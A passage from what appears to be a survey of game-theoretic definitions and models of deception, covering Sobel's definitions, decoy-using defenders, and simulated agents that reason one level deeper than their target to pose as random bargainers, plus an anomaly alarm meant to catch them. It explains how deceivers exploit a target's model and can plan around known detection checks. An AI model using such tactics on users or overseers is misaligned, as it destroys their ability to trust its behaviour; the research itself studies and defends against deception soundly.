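It falls this far every time the card is weak, and there are no passes to raise the average. Each bluff earns a bonus of about 2.35, and the bettor also wins a dollar because the target always folds. The proof fails here because it averages over the true policy, while the target computes its posterior from a different policy. Targets who know only the deceiver's average behaviour across situations can make this kind of error even after long experience.

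Aitchison and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that the target only has to know the set of possible policies, which could be very large. But a larger set weakens the theorem's guarantee. Suppose weak bettors come in two kinds, cautious ones who bluff 5% of the time and reckless ones who always bluff. The target correctly believes that 50% of bettors are strong, 45% are weak and cautious, and 5% are weak and reckless. Now he meets a reckless one, who bets:

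| | Before the bet | After the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 87.3% |
| Weak and cautious | 45% | 3.9% |
| Weak and reckless (the truth) | 5% | 8.7% |
| Weak of either kind | 50% | 12.7% |

The target's belief in the full truth has risen, as the theorem requires. But he wants to know whether the card is weak, and his belief that it is weak has fallen sharply. This will happen whenever a reckless bettor holds a weak card, even though the target knows every policy and how common each is. The guarantee still holds on average across all bettors with weak cards, because the cautious ones reveal their weak cards by passing.

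More evidence does not necessarily help the target. If the reckless bettor could bet on the same card repeatedly without showing it, the target would soon rule out the cautious kind. That would leave the reckless and the strong, at odds of one to ten, so his belief in "weak" would settle at about 9%.

*Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) finds equilibria with a similar structure. The receivers are unsure of the state of the world and the sender's type. A sender who wants them to choose wrongly sends the messages that a well-meaning sender would plausibly send in a different state. Even after infinitely many messages, the receivers disagree about the state and act differently.

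### Sobel's definitions

The bluff moves the target's belief away from the truth on one occasion, even though the bluffing policy moves it towards the truth on average. Sobel (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2020) defines deception for the single occasion. In his model, one player knows the state of the world, and the other sees a message and makes a decision. In the bluffing game, the state is the card and the message is the bet or the pass.

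A message is a *lie* if it has an accepted meaning that does not fit the true state, so a bluff in poker is not a lie, because a bet has no accepted meaning. Saying "my card is strong" while holding a weak card would be a lie even if nobody believed it.

A message is *deceptive* if another available message would have led to beliefs closer to the truth. To make "closer" precise, let μ(· | m) be the target's beliefs after message m. Message m is deceptive if there is another message n, which leaves the truth with some probability, such that

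μ(· | m) = p × μ(· | n) + (1 − p) × f

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and f is a set of beliefs that gives the truth no probability at all. In other words, the beliefs after m are the beliefs after n diluted with something completely false.

When the card is weak, m is the bet and n is the pass. A pass would have made the target certain of "weak", and f is certainty of "strong". After the bet, the target's beliefs are 0.25 × (certainty of "weak") + 0.75 × (certainty of "strong"), so p is 0.25 and the bluff is deceptive. Betting with a strong card is not deceptive, because passing would have led the target further from the truth.

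With more than two types, this definition and −log ρ can rank actions differently by how much they mislead. Suppose a red soldier can choose between two actions. After the first, blue would believe the soldier is red with probability 50%, green with 30% and blue with 20%. After the second, those probabilities would be 40%, 60% and 0%. The second action earns the larger bonus because it makes blue less sure of the truth. It is not deceptive in Sobel's sense, because it also rules out a false type, which no dilution of the first beliefs could do. Sobel proves that his definition requires the probability of the truth to shrink by at least as large a factor as that of every false alternative.

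The third definition is about consequences. A message is *damaging* if another message would have led the target to a decision that was better for him in the true state. If the target were simply paid a dollar for naming the card correctly, the bluff would be damaging, because he would say "strong" after a bet and "weak" after a pass. In the betting game itself, the damage vanishes on average. Facing a bluff, the target gains $2 when he calls and loses $1 when he folds. He calls two times in three, so he gains $1 on average, which is what a pass would have given him. (Strictly, Sobel's basic model does not allow a message to change the target's payoffs directly, as a bet does by raising the stakes.)

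Deception can even help the target, as in Sobel's example of a doctor who spares a dying patient the details of the diagnosis. The US Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, treats a practice as deceptive only if it also has a material effect on the consumer, so its standard is closer to Sobel's definition of damage.

### Why deception takes a model of the target

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the words mean and what the speaker believes, not on the audience. Sellers who exaggerate the quality of their goods are lying, but they deceive nobody if buyers expect the exaggeration and discount the claims correctly.

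The formula for deception, on the other hand, contains μ, the target's interpretation of each message. The deceiver has to know or guess what the target would conclude from a bet and from a pass to compare the two conclusions. This is why Sobel says deception requires a theory of mind. In the terms used earlier, μ is the deceiver's second-order belief.

The formula would work just as well with the target's actual beliefs in place of the deceiver's estimate of them. A red soldier that no longer consults any belief model, or a bird feigning a broken wing, could then satisfy it. So the requirement that the deceiver have such an estimate comes from Sobel's decision about whose version of μ to use. He says the deceiver's view should count if the players start from different priors.

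A target who ignores the messages cannot be deceived, because μ is then the same after a bet and after a pass, so neither leads to worse beliefs than the other. The target may well be wrong, but Sobel does not hold the deceiver responsible for that. Ignoring the messages can lose the target money, however. A target who sticks to 0.5 whatever happens will call every bet. The bettor then does best to stop bluffing and bet only with strong cards, which raises the target's average loss from 33 to 50 cents a game.

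Sobel considers but rejects using the prior as the standard of comparison instead, partly because a deceiver could then be unable to avoid deceiving. For example, a confused target's belief in "weak" might fall from 0.5 to 0.25 after a bet and to 0.4 after a pass. Measured against the prior, a player with a weak card deceives the target whether he bets or passes. Under Sobel's definition, only the bet is deceptive, and at least one message is always non-deceptive.

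His standard has an awkward consequence in pooling equilibria, where the alternative may be an action nobody ever takes. In the pool hall where every visitor borrows a house cue, the strong player deceives the stranger if an expensive cue would have raised the stranger's belief that the player is strong, but not if it would have left that belief unchanged. Yet the visitors behave identically in both cases, and the stranger ends up with the same belief.

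### Is anyone fooled in equilibrium?

Many economists would not call the bluff deception. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, define deception as inducing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them, and they consider such beliefs "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". In their view, a poker bluff exploits a belief that is imprecise but not incorrect. One in four bets is a bluff, so the target who gives "weak" a probability of 0.25 after a bet is right about bets in general.

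*Communication with endogenous deception costs* (2023) reaches a similar position with a different definition. A sender deceives if her message induces a different belief from the one she should have induced in the actual state. If a messaging plan would tempt her to deceive, it is not credible and cannot be part of an equilibrium. Under this definition, following the known policy in the bluffing game would presumably not be deceptive, but secretly betting with every weak card would be.

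Sobel replies that Kartik and colleagues count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the prior information and the equilibrium strategies. That definition rules out false beliefs in equilibrium, so their conclusion follows immediately. Sobel instead compares the target's belief with what the deceiver knows. The bettor knows that the card is weak and could have let the target find out, but chose an action that made "strong" seem three times as likely as "weak". Sobel also disagrees that deception has to involve communication or benefit the deceiver.

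The two sides agree about much of what happens. Kartik and colleagues model a financial analyst who inflates his recommendations. Sophisticated investors allow for the inflation and work out the true value, while credulous ones take the recommendation literally and pay too much. Sobel also classes only the credulous investors as deceived. He accepts that a rational target is not deceived "on average", but adds that such a target knows he will sometimes be misled and can avoid this only by ignoring the messages, which would leave him worse off.

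Kartik and colleagues' definition and Sobel's differ on whether one well-calibrated but misleading belief is enough for deception. Kartik and colleagues' definition usefully separates a target who has made a mistake from one who has merely been unlucky, but it cannot distinguish a bluff from a strong bet, because the target's belief is equally justified after both. Sobel's can, and that distinction seems more important for a definition concerned with what a deceiver does to beliefs about its own type. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) adds the empirical objection that the equilibrium approach implies enemies should ignore each other's cheap talk, whereas in practice such talk often deceives.

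### A defender with a decoy

If deception can occur in equilibrium, a designer can build a deceptive agent by giving it ordinary goals and solving the game. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a game where the defender knows which of two assets is valuable and the attacker does not.

The attacker moves across a four-by-four grid. One asset is four steps from the start and the other is six. Both players know that the near asset is the real one with probability 0.8 and the far one with probability 0.2. At each step, the defender reinforces one asset, and the attacker sees which one. The defender scores a point for each step spent on the real asset and loses 25 if the attacker reaches it. The game ends when the attacker reaches either asset, or after a fixed number of steps. The attacker tries to minimize the defender's score.

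Reinforcing the real asset scores points but gives it away. In equilibrium the defender randomises. If the far asset is real, it starts by reinforcing the far one with probability 0.71 and the near one with probability 0.29. If the near asset is real, the probabilities are 0.16 and 0.84. Multiplying by the priors gives the probability of each combination:

| | Reinforces far asset | Reinforces near asset | Total |
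|---|---|---|---|
| Far asset is real | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.2 |
| Near asset is real | 0.128 | 0.672 | 0.8 |

We can read the attacker's beliefs from the columns. If the defender reinforces the far asset, the probability that it is real rises from 0.2 to 0.142 / 0.270, or 0.53, and the probability that the near asset is real is 0.47. If the defender reinforces the near asset, the probability that the far asset is real drops to 0.08.

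The best policy depends on the attacker's beliefs, which in turn depend on the policy, so the equations contain products of unknowns. Pan and colleagues avoid these products by treating the joint probabilities in the table as the unknowns. This makes the problem a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation that computers solve efficiently. Dividing each entry by its row total then gives the policy.

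In one line of play, the defender begins by reinforcing the far asset and then keeps doing so whichever asset is real. These later moves reveal nothing, so the attacker is still at 0.53 to 0.47 after three steps, when it reaches a square where it must choose. The defender's total score will be:

| | Far asset is real | Near asset is real | Average at 0.53 to 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker heads for the far asset | −19 | 1 | −9.6 |
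| Attacker heads for the near asset | 4 | −25 | −9.6 |

The attacker has no reason to prefer either direction. The stakes determine the belief at which this happens, as they do for the target who is indifferent between calling and folding. The defender brings the attacker's belief to 0.53 because the two averages are equal there. A defender that only wanted to maximise the attacker's uncertainty would have aimed for 0.5.

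The defender averages −16.68 overall. If the attacker knew from the start which asset was real, the average would be −20.6, so keeping the secret improves the defender's result by 19%. Most of this improvement seems to come from simple concealment, judging by the payoffs in Pan and colleagues' paper, although they credit it to the use of decoys. If the defender always reinforces the near asset, whichever is real, the attacker learns nothing and does best to go straight to the near asset. The defender then scores 4 − 25 = −21 in the 80% of games where that asset is real and 0 in the rest, for an average of −16.8. Randomising between the assets improves this by only 0.12.

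The decoy likewise doesn't improve the defender's score against an attacker that plays its equilibrium strategy. In Pan and colleagues' tests, a defender that always reinforced the real asset also scored −16.68 against that attacker. But an attacker that knew of this habit could identify the real asset from the first move and lower the defender's score to −20.6. The defender uses decoys so that the attacker cannot safely trust what it sees, much as the bettor bluffs with some weak cards even though a bluff earns him no more than a pass.

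### Why not reward deception separately?

Pan and colleagues criticise earlier systems for optimising a separate measure of deception at the expense of performance, which they call "deception for the sake of deception". In what they call purposeful deception, the defender misleads the attacker only when this improves the defender's own result. The defender's score does not include the attacker's beliefs, which matter only because they affect where the attacker goes.

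Their criticism of other work on resource allocation also applies to −log ρ. The equilibrium defender would lose an average of 0.42 from that bonus at the first step if the far asset is real, and 0.03 if the near one is. Against an attacker who knows the policy, the highest expected bonus is zero, which the defender gets by acting the same way whichever asset is real. Always reinforcing the near asset and always reinforcing the far asset both earn this zero bonus, but the first scores −16.8 in the game and the second only −19.2.

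The harm done by a separate reward therefore depends on the game and the size of the reward. With full concealment, the defender loses very little if it picks the right asset, but the bettor gives up everything he could have won from his private information. Aitchison and colleagues kept their bonus small so that the agents would not neglect winning.

The linear program used to solve for an equilibrium can grow exponentially with the length of the game, and Pan and colleagues demonstrate it on only 16 squares. Researchers can still add a bonus when training agents in much larger games, where nobody can compute an equilibrium and the agents may not discover deception without the bonus.

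An equilibrium strategy also does not exploit a target's mistakes. One of the attackers that Pan and colleagues tested always runs to the near asset, whatever the defender does, so it cannot be deceived in Sobel's sense and any step spent on a decoy is wasted. The equilibrium defender still uses decoys against it and scores −16.68. A defender that knew how this attacker behaves would reinforce the real asset at every step and score −16.

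## Posing as a random bargainer: deception between agents of different reasoning depth

To exploit a particular target's mistakes, which an equilibrium strategy does not do, a deceiver needs a model of how that target reasons. One way is to assume that the target reasons to some fixed depth and then reason one step further. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) simulated a selfish bargainer that does this. The bargainer convinces its partner that its offers are random, then makes poor offers that the partner sees no point in refusing.

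### Planning in a world that contains other planners

These agents are based on a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). The agent cannot see the state directly. Its actions may change the state, and they bring rewards and observations with known probabilities. The agent keeps a probability for each state, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward.

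In a textbook example, there is a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize worth 10 behind the other. Opening the tiger's door costs 100. Listening costs 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. An agent with one move left should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. At 90%, opening the other door is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as listening.

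If a second agent is also opening doors, an ordinary POMDP can treat its actions only as noise. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) instead adds the second agent to what the first is uncertain about. In its *interactive POMDP*, a state consists of the physical situation and a model of the second agent. The richest kind of model is a type in Harsanyi's sense, which includes the second agent's beliefs about the first agent's type. Alon and colleagues use *persona* to mean everything in the type except the beliefs, such as the agent's preferences and how well it can hear.

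Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that an agent cannot see another's beliefs and can change them only by doing something the other observes. To keep track of those beliefs, the agent has to work out what the other must have seen and how the other would have updated. A deceiver can do the same calculation for actions it has not yet taken.

In practice the nesting stops after a few levels, and even that takes a lot of computation. With ten possible models at each level, three levels of nesting require solving about 1,000 POMDPs.

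### Three depths in a bargaining game

Alon and colleagues used the iterated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1. They split the money that way unless the receiver refuses, in which case both get nothing for that round.

An agent's *depth of mentalising* is the number of layers of "I think that you think" in its model of others. Alon and colleagues start counting at −1:

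- A **depth −1** sender reacts without modelling anyone. One type is random and makes each of the 11 possible offers equally often, whatever the receiver does. The other two are *threshold senders*, which want to keep more than a minimum of 0.1 or 0.5. They prefer low offers, go lower after an acceptance and higher after a refusal.
- A **depth 0** receiver knows these three types and uses Bayes' rule to infer which one it faces. It refuses a threshold sender's low offers to push them up. Refusing a random sender would achieve nothing, so it accepts whatever a random sender offers.
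- A **depth 1** sender has one of the same two thresholds, but it simulates how a depth 0 receiver will interpret each offer and respond to it.

Only the depth 1 sender has a second-order belief. Each agent assumes that its partner is exactly one level below it, as in level-k reasoning. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's definition instead lets an agent consider partners at every lower level.

### What counts as a deceptive policy

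Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, an earlier version of the same work, define a deceptive policy as one that knowingly installs a false belief and meets three conditions. First, it must be at least as rewarding for the deceiver as any other policy, by the deceiver's own calculation. Second, there must be a set of rounds in which the target considers some false type θ* at least as probable as the true type θ†, given the history h of the game so far:

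Pⱼ(θ* | h) ≥ Pⱼ(θ† | h)

As before, j is the target. Third, the false belief must lead j to act against its own interest and in the deceiver's favour.

The second condition concerns only the target's current belief, whereas Aitchison and colleagues compare the belief before and after an action, and Sobel compares the effects of different actions. The condition is therefore easy to meet. If the receiver starts with a probability of one third for each sender, "random" is already as probable as the sender's real threshold before anyone has made an offer. A depth 0 receiver also gives the deceiver's full type zero probability, because its list contains no sender that models the receiver. Alon and colleagues therefore also state the condition for the persona alone, which here is the threshold. Even then, the inequality can hold whether someone deceived the target or the target was wrong all along,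 so the distinction depends on the word "installs".

The first condition excludes ruses that don't benefit the deceiver, and the third excludes Sobel's example of a doctor who misleads a patient for the patient's own good. Sobel would count both as deception.

In the 2026 version, Alon and colleagues add a fourth condition, that the deceiver reasons at greater depth than the target. They reason that a deception lasts only if the target cannot detect it. But this makes greater depth part of the definition, so their simulations cannot show that deception requires greater depth. The condition also excludes the equilibrium bluff in poker, where neither player reasons further than the other.

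Not all of their examples fit the definition. They call it deceptive when a depth 0 receiver refuses offers in order to push a threshold sender upwards, saying that this plants "false beliefs" in the sender's "mind". But a depth −1 sender has no beliefs about the receiver's type, so this example cannot meet the second condition. The refusals manipulate the sender by changing its behaviour for the receiver's benefit, but they don't give anyone a false belief.

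### From action to reward

Deception pays off through a chain of effects. The deceiver's action changes the target's belief, the belief changes the target's policy, and the new policy changes what the deceiver earns later. Alon and colleagues write this with the chain rule of calculus:

∂V′/∂π = (∂V′/∂πⱼ′) × (∂πⱼ′/∂bⱼ′) × (∂bⱼ′/∂π)

Here π is the deceiver's current policy, and bⱼ′ and πⱼ′ are the target's belief and policy in the next round. V′ is the deceiver's expected total reward from then on. From right to left, the factors measure how much the deceiver's policy changes the target's belief, how much that belief changes the target's policy, and how much the target's policy affects V′.

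If any factor is zero, the deceiver gains nothing by changing the receiver's belief. The first effect is zero when the receiver isn't paying attention, and the second is zero when the receiver accepts every offer regardless of what it believes.

Offering 0.5 instead of 0.1 immediately costs the deceiver 0.4, so the deception is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain to earn the money back.

### One generous offer

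Threshold senders choose by a *softmax* rule, which makes better options more likely without ruling out worse ones. The probability of an offer is proportional to e raised to the power of its value divided by a "temperature", here 0.1. An accepted offer a is worth 1 − a − ψ to a sender with threshold ψ. The threshold lowers the value of every offer equally, so it has no effect on the probabilities, and both threshold senders make the same first offers. Each extra step of 0.1 makes an offer about 0.37 times as likely. The probability that a threshold sender opens with 0.5 is therefore

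e⁻⁵ / (1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻² + … + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.0043

A random sender opens with 0.5 one time in 11, or with probability 0.091. If the receiver starts with one third for each sender, the thirds cancel and its posterior for "random" is

0.091 / (0.091 + 0.0043 + 0.0043) ≈ 0.91

This assumes that a threshold sender may offer zero. The 2026 version is ambiguous on this point, and excluding zero would lower the posterior to 0.80.

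Alon and colleagues explain that later low offers do not give the deceiver away because a random sender makes every offer with the same probability. A run of low offers is exactly as likely from a random sender as any other sequence. But Bayes' rule also depends on how likely a threshold sender is to make those offers. Once the receiver has accepted an offer, a threshold sender never goes above it. Applying the published rules to a few possible sequences gives:

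| Offers so far, all accepted | Receiver's probability for "random" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.5, 0.2 | 0.92 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.92 |
| 0.5, 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 | 1 |

Offers of 0.2 are safe because, at this stage, a threshold sender would make them about as often as a random one. A run of 0.1s is more typical of a threshold sender and would undo the false belief within a few rounds. The last row shows how the sender can avoid this with one small increase. A threshold sender would never go from 0.1 up to 0.2 after an acceptance, so the increase rules out both threshold types for good, and no later offer can change the receiver's mind.

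Suppose the deceiver offers 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 in the first three rounds, then 0.1 in each of the nine remaining rounds. It keeps 10.3 units and the receiver gets 1.7. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 might instead start at zero and raise its offer by 0.1 after each refusal. It would reach 0.5 in the sixth round, and each player would earn 3.5 over the last seven rounds.

In Alon and colleagues' simulations, the depth 1 sender opened with a fairly high offer and then cut its offers sharply. The receiver considered "random" the sender's most probable type throughout the 12 rounds and did not change its behaviour. Deceivers with a threshold of 0.1 kept on average 40% more than the receiver expected them to, and those with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70% more.

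### Measuring the target's loss

Alon and colleagues measure the harm as *regret*, which is what the target can expect to earn under its false belief minus what it could have earned with enough depth to see through the deception. If the deceiver has depth 1, the comparison is with a depth 2 receiver. Negative regret means the deception cost the target money.

The target cannot work out what a deeper agent would have done, so Alon and colleagues estimate regret as the target's actual reward minus the reward it expected. In the example above, a receiver sure that the sender was random would expect 0.5 units a round, or 6 in total. It received 1.7, so the estimated regret is −4.3.

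This estimate can exaggerate the harm, because the deception produced the target's expectations. Even if the target had seen through the sender, the sender would not have become a random one that gives away half its money on average. The estimate can also be negative without any deception, since an honest random sender sometimes makes several low offers in a row.

### A buyer who takes the wrong fruit

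Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, found a similar trick in a shopping game. A buyer walks to an apple or an orange and eats it while a seller watches. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer purchases one. The seller knows how far away each fruit was but not which one the buyer prefers. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

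Suppose the apple is one step away and the orange nine, and the buyer values them at 0.5 and 9.5. A depth −1 buyer, which ignores the seller, takes the orange because 9.5 − 9 is more than 0.5 − 1. A depth 0 seller infers that anyone who walks nine steps for an orange must value it at 9 or more, and charges almost 9. Leaving aside the noise in the agents' choices, the buyer gains 0.5 on the walk and about 0.5 on the purchase.

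A depth 1 buyer takes the apple instead, at a loss of 0.5. The seller would expect almost any buyer to do this, so it now prices the two fruits at about 5 each. The buyer then buys the orange and gains about 4.5, and its total rises from 1 to 4.

A depth 2 seller expects this trick. When the apple is very close, the seller learns nothing from the buyer taking it and sets equal prices. The seller still learns from the buyer's choice when the buyer walks to the more distant fruit, because a buyer hiding its preference would have taken the near one. A depth 3 buyer can do little against such a seller and mostly acts like a depth 1 buyer, with slight changes when the two fruits are about equally far away.

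Alon and colleagues measure three aspects of these exchanges:

- The mutual information between the buyer's preferences and its first choice is lower for depth 1 buyers than for depth −1 buyers, especially when one fruit is close.
- The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the seller's beliefs before and after the choice shows how far the seller lets the choice change its mind. A low value means that the seller is sceptical.
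- The same divergence between the buyer's actual policy and the one the seller attributes to it shows how wrong the seller's model is. It is large for a depth 0 seller facing a depth 1 buyer, and much smaller for the next pair up.

The theorem that belief in the truth cannot weaken on average does not apply to the depth 0 seller, because the seller attributes the wrong policy to the buyer. The buyer hides its preference only because this lowers the price, whereas the agent that Strouse and colleagues trained to hide its goal was rewarded for concealment itself.

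Extra depth seems to bring diminishing returns. In the shopping game, the second step cancels most of the advantage of the first, and the third recovers little. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017) describes similar simulations of a repeated trust game, in which an investor gives money to a trustee, who decides how much to return. Trustees who reasoned one level deeper than the investor exploited it, while investors who reasoned one level deeper than the trustee anticipated the deception and invested less. Raising the investor's depth beyond level 4 made no qualitative difference.

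### Why the shallower agent is stuck

The depth 0 receiver calculates correctly, but its list of possible senders doesn't include the actual one. A depth 1 sender's type includes a model of the receiver, so to represent that sender, the receiver would have to represent the sender's model of the receiver itself. If it could do this, it would be a depth 2 agent, and a depth 3 sender could exploit it in turn. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the difficulty to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, which also involve self-reference and limit what formal systems and computers can establish.

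This rules out an agent that correctly models every possible opponent, including those that model it. But a receiver could still detect a particular trick, without any beliefs about the sender's beliefs, by adding a fourth sender to its list that offers 0.5 first and 0.1 ever after, much as the stranger in the pool hall could count "hustler" as a type. After the first two offers, the evidence would favour this sender over a random one by 121 to 1. However, a depth 1 sender that knew about the longer list would choose a different sequence.

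The same agent can also be a deceiver with one partner and a target with another. Alon and colleagues show this in a game with two possible payoff tables. A row player knows which table is in force and a column player does not. The numbers are what the column player pays the row player:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
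| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A depth −1 row player assumes that all columns are equally likely. In table 1 it prefers the top row, whose average payoff is 2, to the bottom row, whose average is 0.67. In table 2 it prefers the bottom row. A depth 0 column player can therefore infer from the chosen row which table is in play, choose the column with zeros and lose nothing.

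A depth 1 row player in table 1 starts with the bottom row. The column player concludes that they are playing table 2, chooses left and loses 4. A depth 2 column player recognises the trick and chooses right, which earns it 2 as long as the row player keeps choosing the bottom row. The depth 1 row player cannot imagine an opponent that does this on purpose, so it attributes its losses to noise in the column player's choices.

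### Refusing to play along

A target that cannot understand a deception can still notice that something is wrong. A random sender is as likely to make any particular sequence of 11 offers as any other, but fewer than one in a million would make 11 offers in a row of 0.2 or less. Bayes' rule will still shift the target's belief toward a random sender if the other types it considers fit the offers even worse.

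The ℵ-IPOMDP, named after the Hebrew letter aleph, adds an alarm that does take account of it. After each round, the receiver simulates 200 games with each type on its list and makes two comparisons:

- It compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program, and checks whether the sequence shrinks about as much as the simulated ones do. Repetitive offers compress too well to look random.
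- It checks whether its total reward is within the range of the simulated totals.

A type that fails either check is ruled out for the rest of the game. If no types remain, the receiver stops making inferences about the sender and refuses every further offer. This costs the receiver money too, but it makes deception less profitable. The deceiver knows how the checks work, so it can predict which behavior will fail them.

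The deceivers still posed as random senders, but they had to vary their offers and give the receivers more. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Against a deceiver with a threshold of 0.1, the best settings raised the receiver's average reward from 0.1 to about 0.2 a round.

The alarm was much less useful to the receiver against a deceiver with a threshold of 0.5. This sender would have given up too much reward by keeping up the pretence, so it soon triggered the refusals. The receiver then averaged less than the 0.1 it would have earned by submitting, except at the most lenient setting of both checks. The sender also lost a great deal. A smaller gap between the two players can therefore mean that both earn less, and the threat helps the receiver only if it changes the sender's behaviour before the receiver has to carry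 it out.

The alarm worked better in the game with two payoff tables. The depth 1 row player noticed that no depth 0 opponent would choose the right column, and switched to the row with the better worst case. In table 1 this is the top row, whose worst payoff is 0. The depth 2 column player's best response was then the middle column, and neither player gained anything from the other.

False alarms are a serious weakness of the mechanism. The most lenient reward check that Alon and colleagues tested accepts only totals between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulations. A random sender therefore has about a 20% chance of failing it in each round, and a single failure is permanent. Even unusually generous senders fail, because their totals are too high. With both checks at their most lenient, the receiver's average reward from honest random senders fell from an expected 0.5 to about 0.4.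 With strict checks, the mechanism wrongly flagged nearly all of them. Alon and colleagues accept that it is too aggressive.

### Thinking too far ahead

Deeper reasoning protects a receiver only if the sender is as sophisticated as the receiver thinks. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, tested depth-2 receivers in an earlier version of the ultimatum game. Threshold senders were less noisy in this version and nearly always opened with an offer of zero, so even an offer of 0.1 was strong evidence that the sender was random.

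The depth 2 receivers did well against the depth 1 senders they expected. They recognised that the senders were only pretending to be random, and deceived them in turn. Receivers that would have accepted any offer pretended to insist on at least 0.35, and senders with a high threshold improved their offers.

One of the two mistakes depth 2 receivers made with simpler senders was being slow to trust a truly random sender, because they expected the same behaviour from a deceiver. They needed five rounds on average to identify a random sender, compared with two for a depth 0 receiver, but this suspicion did them little harm.

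The depth 2 receiver lost more from its other mistake. A depth −1 threshold sender opens lower than a depth 1 deceiver would, so its offers did not fit the receiver's idea of a strategic sender. The receiver concluded that they were random and accepted most of them. A few refusals would have pushed the offers up and revealed the mistake, but the receiver saw no reason to refuse. It ended up with the same false belief as a deceived depth 0 receiver, although the sender had not tried to deceive it.

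Based on these simulations, Alon and colleagues suggest that paranoia may similarly come from reading too much strategy into simple behaviour, whereas psychologists often attribute it to a weak ability to understand other minds. In their example, a friend fails to return your wave. The friend may not have seen you, but you could conclude that the friend chose to ignore you or, with one more step of reasoning, followed you to this street to ignore you.

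The simulations show that excessive depth of reasoning can produce false suspicion, but they include no data from patients. The larger losses came from treating a selfish sender as a harmless random one, which hardly resembles paranoia. Alon and colleagues also point out that an oversensitive alarm would produce false suspicion even in an agent that reasons only at depth 0.

Much of the trouble comes from assuming that a partner is always exactly one level below. A depth 2 receiver that also considered depth −1 threshold senders could recognise their low offers and refuse them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework allows this, but the agent must then solve more models. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that theory of mind involves first deciding whether, and how deeply, to model the other agent's mind, and only then inferring what that agent believes or wants.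 The agents in these simulations skip the first step because their depth is fixed in advance. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon describes current work on agents that adjust their depth to the partner and the situation.

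## Telling the truth until it matters: deceiving a target with a coarse model

The shallower bargainers were fooled because they could not represent a partner who modelled them. A target can also be fooled if its model captures how opponents behave on average but not how their behaviour changes with the situation.

An informant who may be a friend or an enemy can exploit this. During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence took over the radio transmitters of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept sending reports to Moscow. Some early reports were accurate and important. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) guess that the Germans wanted to keep Moscow's trust until a false report could do serious harm. In a 2016 working paper version, they add that the plan did not quite succeed because the network's captured leader managed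 to warn Moscow.

### What a rational receiver believes

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyses relationships in which one agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. Because only actions can show that someone is reliable, an agent can benefit from building a reputation by providing accurate information, and sometimes from exploiting that reputation later.

Ettinger and Jehiel study a game of this kind with 20 periods. In each period the state *s* is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sender learns the state and reports 0 or 1. The receiver then chooses a number *a* between 0 and 1, and afterward finds out the true state. The receiver earns 1 − (*a* − *s*)², and an enemy sender earns (*a* − *s*)². Period 5, the key period, counts five times as much as the others for both players. One sender in five is a friend, who always tells the truth.

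With these payoffs, a receiver who cares only about the current period should choose an action that differs from the report by the probability he assigns to a lie. If the report is 1 and he thinks there is a 30% chance that it is false, he should choose 0.7.

Friends never lie, so a single lie exposes an enemy. After that, in a sequential equilibrium (a stricter version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium), the enemy lies half the time and the receiver ignores the reports. Until then, the enemy must be indifferent about when to tell the first lie. The equilibrium lying rates that Ettinger and Jehiel calculated imply the following beliefs for a receiver who has seen no lie so far:

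| Period | Probability that the sender is an enemy | Chance that such an enemy lies now | Overall chance of a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 48% | 39% |
| 2 | 67% | 46% | 31% |
| 3 | 53% | 39% | 20% |
| 4 | 41% | 20% | 8% |
| 5 (key) | 35% | 100% | 35% |

By period 5 the receiver is more confident than ever that he is dealing with a friend. Yet he is over four times as cautious as in period 4, because he knows that any enemy who has not lied yet will lie now.

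Few enemies wait until the key period to lie, because the receiver is cautious. If they all told the truth until then, he would believe every early report but expect a lie in period 5, the key period, with probability 0.8. An enemy would then earn only 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 over the five periods. An enemy who lied in period 1 instead would earn 1 immediately and a quarter of each later period's weight, for a total of 3. In equilibrium, only 14% of enemies use what Ettinger and Jehiel call the deceptive tactic, which is to tell the truth four times and then lie in the key period.

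The same pattern occurs when the enemy makes no reports. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a known enemy that may have a secret source. An enemy with a source waits a while before using its information so that it appears ignorant, and its target then acts more openly.

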